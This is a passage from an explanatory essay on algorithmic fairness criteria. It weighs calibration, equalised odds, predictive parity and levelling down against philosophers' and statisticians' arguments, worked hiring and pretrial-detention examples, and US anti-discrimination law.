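| Average score of people who get heads | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| Average score of people who get tails | 0.31 | 0.48 |

The algorithm ignores the rooms, uses only the relevant fact about each person, and predicts as well as anything could. Hedden concludes that it is perfectly fair. Of the eleven criteria that Hedden collected, it satisfies only calibration within groups. If that is right, the other ten, including equal opportunity, equalised odds and predictive parity, are not necessary for fairness. Hedden also argues directly for calibration, on the grounds that without it the same score is different evidence for members of different groups, which seems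 to amount to treating them differently because of their group. Hedden thinks that violating the other ten criteria may be evidence of unfairness, but is not even partly unfair in itself.

One objection is that the predictions in the example have no consequences for anyone. Hedden answers that we could attach prizes and penalties to them, and that luck would then play a large part but nobody would be treated unfairly because of their room. The argument also works without coins, since a researcher could randomly assign real borrowers with calibrated scores to rooms and the same criteria could fail.

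Hedden's example is a pure case of unequal information at equal base rates. By the measure used earlier, the labels explain 37.5 percent of the variance in outcomes in room A and 4 percent in room B. But they give everyone's exact chance of heads, so nobody could have known more about room B before the coins were tossed. Suppose instead that the ten coins labelled 0.6 are five with a 0.9 chance of heads and five with a 0.3 chance, and that somebody has painted the average over the true labels. The labels are still calibrated and the expected error rates are unchanged, yet a person holding a 0.9 coin can now complain that somebody hid a better label. The example proves that unequal error rates can be fair, but not that they are fair when they result from bad data.

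### Replies to the coin example

Di Bello and Gong agree that Hedden's algorithm is fair, because it has all the information there is about each person. Real algorithms have only some of that information, so Di Bello and Gong think the same violations could be unfair in practice. To test the criteria in more realistic conditions, they simulated two groups whose outcomes depended on 20 attributes, some of which were distributed differently in each group, and trained models on between zero and 20 of them. As they added attributes, accuracy improved and the two groups' positive predictive values converged. The gaps in error rates rose and fell erratically, and disappeared only when a model used no attributes or predicted perfectly. Di Bello and Gong conclude that equal error rates deserve little weight. They give more weight to "conscientiousness", which mainly means using as much relevant information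 as possible, like a doctor who checks all of a patient's symptoms instead of a few.

Their simulation gave the models more information about both groups, which helps to explain why accuracy and predictive parity improved together. In the hiring example, suppose the test starts out equally poor for both groups and then improves only for group A. Under the lenient rule, group A's false discovery rate falls from 0.44 to 0.29 while group B's stays at 0.44. The employer is now more conscientious and more accurate but no longer satisfies predictive parity.

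Di Bello and Gong also argue that unequal error rates don't mean that individuals face unequal prospects, because an algorithm treats people with the same features in the same way. That is true of two applicants with unclear results, but equally qualified applicants from different groups don't have the same chance of getting an unclear result. Di Bello and Gong consider a related objection, that black applicants may suffer more false loan refusals because they had less access to income, education and health care earlier in life. They reply that the pattern can reverse, because when they left out the attributes that differed between groups, the group with the higher base rate had the lower false positive rate. Unequal error rates can therefore favour a disadvantaged group. This is a good reason to check which group an inequality hurts, but it doesn't answer the objection in cases where black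 applicants do suffer more false refusals.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* describes two other replies. Hu attacks calibration, the one criterion that Hedden keeps. A score that is calibrated for men and for women will not be calibrated for every other group they belong to unless it predicts perfectly, so Hu denies that it means the same thing for everyone. This objection is weak against the coin example, because an exact chance is calibrated for any group chosen before the toss, but it is stronger against a real lender's score. Lazar and Stone reject Hedden's method, because they deny that a reason of fairness has to apply in every imaginable world, including one where people are grouped by room. If a model works worse for a group because of past injustice, that history is itself a reason to care about the gap. In their view, a model is unfair if it is less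 accurate for a disadvantaged group and its developer could improve it without unreasonably compromising predictions for others. This makes unequal measurement a fault, but the remedy is to collect better data on the group that is measured less accurately rather than to make less accurate decisions about the other group.

### Hellman on belief, action and the weight of errors

Hellman (2020) argues in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* that predictive parity concerns what we should believe about a person, while fairness usually concerns what we should do. A doctor may believe that a baby found in a house with a bat almost certainly doesn't have rabies, and still treat the baby because untreated rabies is fatal. A juror who is 75 percent sure that a man punched somebody should acquit him in a criminal trial but find him liable in a civil one, because a mistaken conviction is more serious than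 a mistaken finding of liability.

If the harm from mistakes should guide action, a fair system must weigh mistakes equally for each group. It would plainly be discrimination to convict black defendants whenever guilt was more likely than not, and white defendants only when it was beyond reasonable doubt. Hellman observes that a standard of proof can also be expressed as a ratio of errors, as in William Blackstone's maxim that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If the ratio of false positives to false negatives differs between groups, the system appears to treat wrongful punishment as less serious for one of them. On ProPublica's counts, the false positive rate of COMPAS is 1.6 times its false negative rate for black defendants, and about half its false negative rate for white defendants.

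Hellman admits that this appearance can mislead. If the police arrested the first 100 people they met, the evidence against most of them would be so weak that a court applying its usual standard of proof would produce a very different ratio of errors. In Hedden's example, the ratio of the two error rates is 3 in room A and 1 in room B, although the algorithm uses the same cutoff for both. The ratio can also be equal across groups when the error rates differ. Under the strict rule in the hiring example, the ratio is zero in both groups because nobody unqualified gets a job, yet the employer turns away 80 percent of the qualified people in group B and 40 percent in group A.

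Hellman treats an unequal ratio as a sign of possible unfairness, not as unfairness itself. It gives a court or a developer a reason to spend money on checking the data, especially where policing affects arrest records, and to ask whether the algorithm compounds an earlier injustice. For example, a parole board might keep a man in prison because he was abused as a child and people abused as children are more likely to reoffend. The prediction may be accurate, but the board would be using the abuse he suffered to justify harming him further.

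Hellman also discusses an exam, three-quarters multiple choice and one-quarter essays, that measures women's knowledge more reliably than men's. Suppose the errors all favour men, so some poorly prepared men get good grades. A well-prepared man can't distinguish himself from them, but neither can a well-prepared woman if nobody reading the grades knows the students' sex. Hellman concludes that the exam doesn't treat men unfairly compared with women. The well-prepared students could claim only that everyone has a right to the best available test, and Hellman doubts that such a right exists.

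This reasoning fits the lenient rule, under which every qualified applicant in both groups gets a job, but not the strict rule. If the exam's errors went against men, well-prepared men would miss out on good grades that equally prepared women received, and hiding the students' sex would not help them. Hellman allows for this, saying that the direction of the errors matters and that underrating a group may well be worse than overrating it.

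### Whether calibration is itself required

Hedden and Long both make calibration a condition of fairness, at least when the thresholds are right. Loi and Heitz (2022), in *Is calibration a fairness requirement?*, argue that whether fairness requires calibration depends on how people use the scores. They borrow a definition of discrimination from the philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen. Roughly, it requires that someone treats a person worse because they belong to a socially important group, and that many such acts would leave the group worse off.

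In Loi and Heitz's first case, Ann and Bob use a system that estimates the chance that they will enjoy a film. Watching a film they like is worth 1, watching one they dislike is worth −1, and skipping it is worth 0, so they should watch any film with a chance above one-half. If the chances are spread evenly between 0 and 1, Ann, whose scores are calibrated, gains an average of 0.25 per recommendation. The scores for men are not calibrated, so Bob sometimes watches films he will probably dislike and skips others he would probably enjoy. He gains less than Ann, and Loi and Heitz conclude that the system discriminates against men. Equal error rates would not protect Bob, because two groups can make equally many mistakes and lose very different amounts. Someone who watches a film they have a 10 percent chance of enjoying loses 0.8 on average, but only 0.2 if the chance is 40 percent.

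The same reasoning can apply to a calibrated score. Suppose the system knows nothing about men's tastes and gives every film a score of 0.5 for Bob, who enjoys half of them. His scores are calibrated, but his average gain is zero whatever he does. If miscalibration is discriminatory because it leaves people worse off, then poor measurement can be discriminatory too.

In their second case, a judge decides which prisoners to release, and the only harm that counts is keeping a harmless prisoner, one who would not reoffend, in prison. The judge starts from calibrated risks but uses different cutoffs for men and women, so that the same share of harmless prisoners stay in prison in each group. The label "high risk" now means a different chance of reoffending for each sex, but neither sex suffers more harm on average, so Loi and Heitz find no discrimination. This result depends on averaging the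 harm only over harmless prisoners. If half of the men and 40 percent of the women would reoffend, and the judge keeps 30 percent of the harmless prisoners of each sex in prison, then 15 percent of all the men and 18 percent of all the women suffer the harm. Loi and Heitz acknowledge in a note that the equality can disappear when the average includes everyone. Also, only the final label violates calibration, not the underlying risks, so the case counts against predictive parity more than against Hedden's criterion.

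Hinsch (2026), in *Framing Computational Fairness and Non-Discrimination*, reaches the opposite conclusion about predictive parity and makes equal positive and negative predictive values the only formal test of a fair procedure. He argues that because fewer women than men have held leadership positions, employers have less data on successful women, so their predictions about female applicants are less reliable. Hinsch thinks that estimates based on too little information are always unfair to some extent, and that exposing one group to a higher risk of misjudgement than another is discriminatory.

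Hinsch measures that risk by the false discovery rate, because the false positive rate assumes knowledge of the true outcome, which the employer doesn't have, and leaves out the prediction, which the employer does have. Hinsch appeals to the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's principle that a probability estimate should use all the available evidence. But that principle supports using the individual score, because a false discovery rate also leaves out evidence by averaging over everyone selected. An employer who hires people with unclear results knows that each of them has a 50 percent chance of being qualified, whichever group they belong to. On Hinsch's test this employer discriminates, because the two groups' false discovery rates differ. The employer could pass the test by hiring people from group A whom it knows to be unqualified, but this would not make its judgements about group B any more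 reliable. Hinsch identifies a real unfairness, but equal predictive values don't show that the employer has removed it.

### Comparing only people who are alike

Beigang (2023), in *Reconciling Algorithmic Fairness Criteria*, tries to keep both equalised odds and predictive parity. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Beigang proposes that an auditor pair people from the two groups who differ only in group membership, then check both criteria among those pairs. The matched groups have the same mix of people, so differences in base rates no longer bring the two criteria into conflict.

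In the hiring example, the result depends on what the auditor matches people by. Matching by test result gives 60 pairs, of whom 10 are certainly good, 40 are unclear and 10 are certainly bad. Under the lenient rule, both matched groups have a false positive rate of 0.67 and a false discovery rate of 0.40, so both criteria hold. But the auditor has left out 40 people from each group, and their results account for the difference between the good test and the poor one. If the auditor matches people only by whether they are qualified, nobody is left out and both criteria fail as before. The first method checks whether the employer treats the same evidence alike and the second checks whether equally qualified people have the same chance, but matching cannot settle which of these fairness requires.

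Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that if being a woman in a given society partly consists in being steered away from mathematics, then a man and a woman with the same mathematical record do not differ only in sex. An auditor who matches them is therefore relying on a disputed view of what sex is.

### Does supplying more information create a claim?

Groups rarely supply information in a way that deserves a reward, which weakens the objection that equalised odds unfairly cancels the advantage of a group that supplies more of it. Hinsch mentions young people with low credit scores, who often have no credit history because they have had little time to build one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Grant points out that disadvantaged people often lack the features that predict good outcomes, so a reliable borrower in a poor neighbourhood struggles to show that she differs from her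 neighbours. Grant calls this "evidentiary unfairness". Long records can also come from surveillance, as when a heavily policed community supplies a great deal of data without choosing to. Di Bello and Gong decline to recommend collecting extra data only on selected groups, because it could increase surveillance of people who are already marginalised.

Some people do choose to provide information. A borrower might send a lender two years of bank statements, for example, and her effort may give her a claim to have the lender read them. It gives no claim to other members of her group who made no such effort.

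An innocent person in a badly measured group has a stronger complaint than critics of equal error rates usually acknowledge. Under the lenient rule, a harmless defendant in group B is twice as likely to go to jail as one in group A, and he did nothing to cause the difference. Hinsch considers a similar complaint from an airline passenger who knows that he isn't carrying a bomb. Because the passenger knows he is innocent, he can use the false positive rate to work out his risk of being wrongly stopped. Hinsch argues that security staff can't be required to act on what only the passenger knows. This is a good answer if the passenger demands to be let through, but he can still demand better scanners, since that doesn't require anyone to take his word.

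Group A, the better-measured group, also has a claim that doesn't depend on what its members deserve. If an employer knows that an applicant is qualified, the applicant can object to being refused as if the employer didn't know. Equalised odds creates such refusals in group A without giving anyone in group B a job. The employer can respect both this claim and group B's claim to better measurement by improving the test. The two claims conflict only when improvement is impossible or costs too much.

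### Levelling down and the egalitarian answer

Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) object in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* that many fairness methods reach equality by levelling down, which means making better-served groups, or even every group, worse off without helping anybody. They found that researchers in the field don't do the measurement and analysis needed to justify this.

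The objection has an older form in moral philosophy. Derek Parfit pointed out that if equality is good in itself, then it would be in one way better for everyone to be blind than for only some people to be, even though nobody would benefit. Many people find this absurd. They think a change cannot be better in any respect if it is better for no one, so equality reached by levelling down, which is better for no one, is worth nothing.

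Larry Temkin, who defends equality, rejects the first step. Most people think it is in one respect bad for the wicked to flourish while the good suffer, even if making the wicked worse off would benefit nobody. So they accept that justice can matter apart from its benefits to particular people, and equality might matter in the same way. Temkin thinks other values can outweigh equality, so he doesn't conclude that we should blind anyone. Someone who accepts his argument can still think it monstrous for a court to jail 20 people from group A whom it knows to be harmless, only to match the rate of wrongful detention in group B.

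An egalitarian can also argue that levelling down benefits some people. If courts wrongly jail one group twice as often as another, the first group's members may feel that the state regards them as second-class citizens, and equal rates could improve their standing. Lowering the higher rate would do this, but it is hard to see how jailing more innocent people from the other group would reassure them.

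The objection is weaker when the number of places is fixed, as it was for the employer with 40 jobs to fill, because every job that group A loses goes to group B. Parfit suggested replacing equality with priority, the view that benefits matter more the worse off their recipients are. On that view, moving jobs from group A to group B could be justified if people in group B were already much worse off, but would be hard to justify if the groups differed only in how well the test worked for them.

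## Which decision rules use extra information and still limit disparities?

In the hiring example, the strict and lenient rules each use all the information from the test and apply a single threshold to every applicant, but they leave the gaps in error rates that equalised odds is meant to remove.

### One threshold for everybody

*Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues, 2017) proves that a single risk threshold is the best rule for a court deciding whom to detain before trial. Let p be a defendant's chance of committing a violent crime if released, and let c be the harm of detaining one person, expressed as an equivalent number of violent crimes. Detaining the defendant has an expected benefit of p − c and releasing them has a benefit of zero, so the total benefit is highest when the court detains exactly the people whose p is above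 c. A single threshold is also best if the court can detain only a fixed number of people, because replacing a detainee who has a 40 percent risk with one who has a 20 percent risk prevents less crime.

If the court must also have equal false positive rates, which the paper calls "predictive equality" (not the same as predictive parity), the best rule uses a different threshold for each group. Thresholds are still best within a group because they prevent more crime at the same false positive rate. Suppose a court detains ten people with a 20 percent risk and releases others from the same group with a 50 percent risk. Releasing the ten would free eight harmless people. The court could then detain 16 of the people with a 50 percent risk, eight of them harmless, without changing the group's false positive rate, and it would prevent eight crimes instead of two.

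To measure the cost of such rules, Corbett-Davies and colleagues trained their own risk model on 3,377 defendants from ProPublica's data and detained the same share, 30 percent, under every rule:

| Rule | Share of detainees whom a single threshold would release | Estimated increase in violent crime by released defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | 17% | 9% |
| Equal false positive rates | 14% | 7% |
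| Equal detention rates among people with similar numbers of prior convictions | 10% | 4% |

The single threshold detained 32 percent of the black defendants who did not go on to commit a violent crime, compared with 14 percent of the white ones.

These figures come from one county and rely on arrests to measure crime. They also provide little evidence about unequal measurement. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) reports that 21 percent of black and 12 percent of white defendants in the county were rearrested for violence. Predictions were about equally good for both groups, with an AUC of 0.76 for black and 0.75 for white defendants. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen reoffender has a higher score than a randomly chosen non-reoffender.

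Corbett-Davies and Goel argue that equalising false positive rates can hurt both groups. Suppose society is willing to detain four people to prevent one violent crime, so the right threshold for detention is a 25 percent risk of violent crime. The most efficient way to equalise the rates in Broward County is to lower the threshold to 17 percent for white defendants and raise it to 31 percent for black defendants. (The paper gives these two figures the wrong way round, but later describes the white threshold as too strict.) The court then jails some white defendants when the benefit doesn't justify it and releases some black defendants it should detain, whose victims would mostly come from the defendants' own communities.

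This argument assumes that detention does equal damage whoever the defendant is. Corbett-Davies and Goel, like Long, accept that a different threshold may be right if the damage differs. Their other exceptions include a lender without enough capital for every good borrower, which may give priority to one group, and a university, which may want a varied class instead of the applicants who are best when judged individually.

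The case for using the same risk threshold for everyone is strongest when a decision affects only the person concerned. Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues (2023) give the example of diabetes screening in a much expanded version of the same paper. Doctors who test everyone with at least a 1.5 percent risk would screen 81 percent of Asian Americans and 69 percent of white Americans. Among people without diabetes, they would screen 79 and 67 percent, so false positive rates are unequal. To screen the same share of each group, doctors could raise the threshold to 2.2 percent for Asian patients and lower it to 1 percent for white patients. No patient would benefit from this change, because some Asian patients would miss a worthwhile test and some white patients would have one that isn't worth the trouble.

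Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues also prove that, for almost every set of risk distributions, the best policy violates both demographic parity and equal false positive rates. Exact equality would be a coincidence, so its absence is poor evidence of unfairness. The theorem doesn't establish how large the gaps will be, and a large gap can still be worth reducing.

A court can reduce disparities while keeping a single threshold. Besides better data, Corbett-Davies and colleagues suggest raising the threshold for everyone, or replacing jail with supervision so that mistakes do less harm. Suppose a court has the same test as the employer. Under the lenient rule, it jails 40 percent of the harmless people in group A and 80 percent of those in group B. If it requires a risk above 50 percent, it jails no harmless people in either group and still uses everything it knows about group A. But it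 also releases 20 more reoffenders per 100 people in group A and 40 more per 100 in group B.

### Why calibration does not reward accuracy

A single threshold is only as fair as the risk estimates it is applied to. The usual check is calibration within groups, but a score can pass this check even if it uses little of the available information. For example, a score that gives everyone their group's base rate is calibrated, but it doesn't distinguish between members of the same group.

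Corbett-Davies and Goel compare this weakness to redlining, the practice of refusing loans to whole neighbourhoods, by which American lenders excluded black borrowers. Suppose that half the applicants in a neighbourhood have a 95 percent chance of repaying and half have a 55 percent chance, and that the lender could tell them apart by their credit histories. If the lender looks only at the address, it gives everyone a score of 75 percent. That score is calibrated, since 75 percent of them do repay. But if the lender requires a score of at least 80 percent, it will refuse them all, including those with a 95 percent chance of repaying.

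Ignoring information about a group can also favour it. In an example from Corbett-Davies and colleagues, 20 percent of both black and white defendants would reoffend, and a court detains anyone with at least a 30 percent risk. The court uses prior arrests to divide black defendants into groups with risks of 10, 20 and 40 percent, but gives every white defendant a score of 20 percent. The scores are calibrated and the threshold is the same for everyone, yet the court detains only black defendants. Whether a group gains or loses when all its members receive its average score depends on which side of the threshold that average lies.

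The same method can equalise error rates. Using the Broward data, Corbett-Davies and Goel gradually merged low-risk and high-risk black defendants and assigned everyone in each merged group the group's average risk. At a threshold of 25 percent, the false positive rate for black defendants did not fall to the white rate until the AUC for black defendants had dropped from 0.76 to 0.57, barely better than chance. A developer required only to equalise false positive rates could therefore comply by making predictions about black defendants almost uninformative.

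As with any oblivious test, an auditor who sees only scores and outcomes can't tell such a score from one based on poor data. The omission may also be unintentional. Corbett-Davies and colleagues used a standard method to train a model with an AUC of 0.75, compared with 0.73 for the COMPAS scores, so even a commercial score had left some information unused. They conclude that auditors need to inspect the algorithm itself.

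### Proper scoring rules

A proper scoring rule is a penalty for inaccurate probabilities, designed so that a forecaster expects the lowest penalty by reporting the true chance. One such rule is the squared difference between the score and the outcome. Take an applicant with an 80 percent chance of repaying. If the lender's score is r, the expected penalty is 0.8(1 − r)² + 0.2r². The table compares it with the plain difference between score and outcome, which is not a proper scoring rule:

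| Score given | Expected squared penalty | Expected plain difference |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.32 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The squared penalty is lowest for the honest score of 0.8, while the plain difference is lowest for a score of 1 and so rewards exaggeration.

Unlike calibration, the squared penalty distinguishes an uninformative score from an informative one. In the hiring example, giving everyone the base rate of 0.5 results in an average penalty of 0.25. Using the test lowers the penalty to 0.20 for group B, where 80 percent of applicants still score 0.5, and to 0.10 for group A, where 40 percent do.

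Reich and Vijaykumar (2021), in *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness*, use a standard formula that divides the penalty into two parts:

average (score − outcome)² = average (score − best score)² + average (outcome − best score)²

The best score is the true chance of a positive outcome given all the available features. The first part of the penalty is the extra error from using a worse score, and the second is the error that remains even with the best one. If the employer used the base rate as the score for everyone in group A, 0.15 of the penalty of 0.25 would come from ignoring the test and 0.10 from the test's limits. An auditor with access to the features can estimate the first part by training a better model.

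Scoring rules work well as a target for each group separately, because discarding information about either group raises its penalty. Requiring equal penalties across groups is a poor use of them, because the employer could comply by hiding two-thirds of the conclusive results in group A, which would raise that group's penalty to 0.20. Base rates also distort comparisons between groups. If only 10 percent of a group repays, giving everyone a score of 0.1 produces a penalty of 0.09, which is lower than group A's 0.10 even though the score doesn't distinguish people who repay from those who don't.

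### Multicalibration

Multicalibration, which Úrsula Hébert-Johnson and colleagues proposed in 2018, is a stronger form of calibration. It requires a score to be approximately calibrated on each of many overlapping subgroups, such as women, people over 60, people with long credit histories, and combinations of these.

A developer can achieve this with an algorithm that repeatedly corrects the scores. The algorithm looks for a subgroup and a score at which the average outcome differs noticeably from the score, moves those people's scores to the observed average, and searches again. In the redlined neighbourhood, it would find that applicants with good credit histories have a score of 0.75 but repay 95 percent of the time. It would raise their scores to 0.95, then lower the remaining applicants' scores to 0.55. These corrections reduce the average squared penalty from about 0.19 to 0.15. Every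 correction lowers the penalty, which can't fall below zero, so the process must end.

Multicalibration therefore prevents a lender from ignoring facts that would help good applicants, but only if the list includes subgroups defined by those facts. If the list contains only neighbourhoods, the score of 0.75 passes. The lender also needs enough records in each subgroup to estimate its repayment rate.

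Multicalibration keeps all the information about the better-measured group, but it can't equalise the two groups. If the test is the employer's only information, its scores of 1, 0.5 and 0 already satisfy multicalibration, because the employer can't tell which people with unclear results are qualified.

### Calibrated scores with equal errors at the cutoff

A calibrated score can have equal error rates at one particular cutoff without contradicting the impossibility theorems, as in the example with 100 applicants in each group. Reich and Vijaykumar worked out when such scores exist for a known cutoff and how to construct them.

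A set of decisions can come from calibrated scores with a given cutoff exactly when two conditions hold in every group. The share of positive outcomes must be at least the cutoff among people who get a yes, and below the cutoff among people who get a no. If both hold, the developer can score each person by the share of positive outcomes among people in their group who got the same decision.

For two groups, the requirement depends on the cutoff. A solution always exists if the cutoff is above both base rates, because the lender could refuse everyone, or below both, because the lender could approve everyone. If the cutoff is between them, both groups' ROC curves must pass above a certain point. For the orange and blue groups, with base rates of 67 and 50 percent, a cutoff of 60 percent puts that point at a false positive rate of 33 percent and a true positive rate of 50 percent. A moderately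 good score would meet this condition. Better features raise the curves, which gives the developer more solutions, including more accurate ones.

Reich and Vijaykumar then search for the solution that costs the decision-maker least, and among the scores that produce it, for the most accurate. Their method removed the gap in error rates from the COMPAS risk labels while keeping the scores calibrated. They also tested a version for equal opportunity on the survey that Reich used in her study of affirmative information, assuming that a default costs a lender ten times as much as refusing a good borrower:

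| Method | Lender's loss | True positive rate: more educated / less educated | False positive rate: more educated / less educated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most accurate score | 0.517 | 0.795 / 0.661 | 0.341 / 0.255 |
| Calibrated score with equal opportunity | 0.532 | 0.727 / 0.727 | 0.299 / 0.339 |
| Most accurate score without sensitive features | 0.591 | 0.603 / 0.518 | 0.202 / 0.230 |

Equal opportunity raised the lender's loss by 3 percent, and keeping the scores calibrated did not raise it further. Under equal opportunity, about seven in every 100 good borrowers in the more educated group lost a loan. Leaving out sensitive features, a common precaution, was worse for the lender and for good borrowers in both groups.

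This route still discards information. It makes the same decisions as the post-processing that Hardt and colleagues proposed, and it has to blur the original scores to produce those decisions from calibrated scores. An employer using the strict rule under equalised odds hires only 10 of the 30 people in group A whom the test proves qualified. The 90 people it refuses can all be given a score of 0.44, because 40 of them are qualified. That score is correct as an average, but the employer would hire 20 of them if it saw their test results, so the method depends on hiding those results from whoever makes the decision.

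### Allowing small gaps

In *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) object that practitioners rarely need exact equality. They ask how often false positive rates, false negative rates and positive predictive values can all be nearly equal when base rates differ.

They first counted the combinations of rates that are arithmetically possible. With gaps of up to 5 percentage points, they found many solutions for base rates less than 20 points apart, and more when base rates were near 50 percent. Chouldechova's identity explains why there are more near 50 percent, because it depends on the ratio of positive to negative people. That ratio differs between the groups by a factor of 1.5 when base rates are 40 and 50 percent, but by a factor of 2.25 when they are 10 and 20 percent.

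They then looked for solutions in five real data sets, covering exam results, loans, diabetes and American census questions. For each of 32 combinations of an outcome and a trait such as sex or race, they used a program to look for a way to choose a given number of people that kept all three measures in each group between 0.8 and 1.2 times those of a reference group. The program found a solution for every number tried in 15 combinations, for some numbers in 14, and for none in three. The failures included a Ukrainian language exam with base rates of 4 percent for girls and 11 percent for boys.

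Those results are weaker evidence than they seem because the program had access to everyone's true outcome. It was designed to get 30 percent of its selections wrong. The results prove that suitable selections exist, but Bell and colleagues leave open whether a model could find them using the information available before the outcome.

Comparing false negative rates by their ratio also hides large differences when few people are selected. In the diabetes data, 90 percent of the women and 45 percent of the men had the disease, yet the program found solutions when it selected 5 to 10 percent of patients. If all three ratios are within the limits, Chouldechova's identity implies that a woman with diabetes is at most about a third as likely to be selected as a man with diabetes. The false negative rates still look similar because the program misses most sick patients of both sexes.

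How well allowing small gaps protects the better-measured group depends on the size of the gaps. Equal base rates remove the conflict that Bell and colleagues study, but not the one in the hiring example. In that example, the true positive rate exceeds the false positive rate by 0.6 in group A and by at most 0.2 in group B. If each rate may differ by 5 points between the groups, the difference in group A can be no more than 0.3, so the employer must still give up half the value of the test for that group. To use its full value, the employer needs a tolerance of 20 points, as in the earlier example of relaxed equalised odds.

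### The fairness-accuracy frontier

Liang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithm Design*, describe the whole range of compromises between accuracy and equality. They define an error for each group, such as the share of wrong decisions about its members. One algorithm is better than another if it has lower errors for both groups and a smaller gap between them. The fairness-accuracy frontier consists of the results that no available algorithm can improve on in this sense.

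The shape of the fairness-accuracy frontier depends on the inputs. Inputs are *group-balanced* if each group's best algorithm makes fewer errors for that group than for the other. Moving from one group's best algorithm to the other's then passes through a point where the errors are equal. A policymaker can therefore equalise the errors by trading one group's accuracy for the other's, so with group-balanced inputs, fairness never justifies raising both groups' errors.

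Inputs that are not balanced are *group-skewed*, meaning that one group has lower errors even under the algorithm that is best for the other. Liang and colleagues suggest that this may happen when the same facts matter for both groups but are measured better for one. This is the case in the hiring example, where at least 40 percent of decisions about group B are wrong and the employer can get group A's errors down to 20 percent. With skewed inputs, the frontier includes results that narrow the gap only by making decisions worse. Choosing one of these is justified only for someone who values a smaller gap in itself, which is the issue in the dispute over levelling down. The problem also occurs in real data, since Liang and colleagues found skewed inputs in one of the two healthcare data sets they examined.

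The frontier also helps to show when excluding an input makes sense. Suppose a policymaker wants equal errors but can only restrict the employer's information, and the employer will then make as few mistakes as it can:

| Information the employer receives | Wrong decisions about A | Wrong decisions about B |
|---|---|---|
| All test results | 20% | 40% |
| All of B's results, with two-thirds of A's conclusive results hidden | 40% | 40% |
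| Half of the conclusive results hidden in both groups | 35% | 45% |
| No test results | 50% | 50% |

A policymaker who may treat the groups differently would hide some of group A's results and have no reason to ban the test. If the law requires the same treatment for both groups, hiding more results narrows the gap but makes decisions about both groups worse, and the errors become equal only when the employer has no test at all. Liang and colleagues prove more generally that if policymakers may use group membership, banning any other input that affects decisions is worse for every policymaker who values accuracy and fairness as the paper defines them. If policymakers may not use group membership, a complete ban can be the best choice for some of them. They apply this to university admissions, where a ban on considering race can give a college that cares about equality a reason to drop standardised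 tests.

Banning the use of group membership makes every such policymaker worse off if the remaining inputs are group-balanced. The ban can also hurt the group it is meant to protect, because the same facts may predict different outcomes for different groups. Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues found that women with a COMPAS score of 7 reoffended about as often as men with a score of 5, so a court that ignores sex holds women to a stricter standard.

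### Legal limits in the United States

American law restricts group-specific thresholds, especially those based on race. Corbett-Davies and colleagues point out that a court using such thresholds might release a black defendant and detain an equally risky white one. This would probably trigger strict scrutiny, the most demanding test courts apply under the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection. In *SFFA v. Harvard* (2023), the Supreme Court barred colleges from explicitly considering race in admissions, though applicants may still describe how race has affected their lives.

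Statutes limit private companies too. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 bars employers from using different cutoffs on employment tests because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act bars lenders from discriminating by race or sex, so an American bank could hardly adopt the race-specific thresholds in Hardt and colleagues' credit study.

Courts have been more willing to allow risk assessments to use sex than race. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court accepted a tool that scores men and women differently, on the grounds that this made it more accurate. Corbett-Davies and Goel note that the court was deciding a due process claim and did not rule on equal protection. Using race as an input could raise the same objections as a race-specific threshold, but leaving it out sometimes does not reduce accuracy. For example, adding race to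 the Broward County model did not improve its AUC.

Disparate-impact law gives companies a reason to look for disparities, but it doesn't oblige them to equalise error rates, since an accurate and necessary test may be lawful despite a gap. Since *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), an employer can be liable for a requirement that excludes more members of one group, even without meaning to discriminate, unless the requirement is justified. In that case, the company had demanded a high school diploma that had little to do with the work. A 2019 Idaho bill would have required equal error rates in pretrial risk tools, but it did not pass.

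In April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact liability (Executive Order 14281). In December 2025, the Justice Department removed such liability from its regulations for organisations that receive federal money. An executive order can't repeal a statute, though, and workers can still bring disparate-impact claims themselves under the employment provisions of the Civil Rights Act. The order weakens federal pressure on companies to find and reduce disparities, but it doesn't make group-specific thresholds any more lawful.

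Reich's proposal to gather extra data on a disadvantaged group could face a similar objection if a lender chose the group by race, because the lender would then assess applicants differently by race. Her own simulation divided people by education, which these laws do not protect. An employer avoids the problem by giving everyone a better test, which can be designed to resolve cases the old test left unclear.
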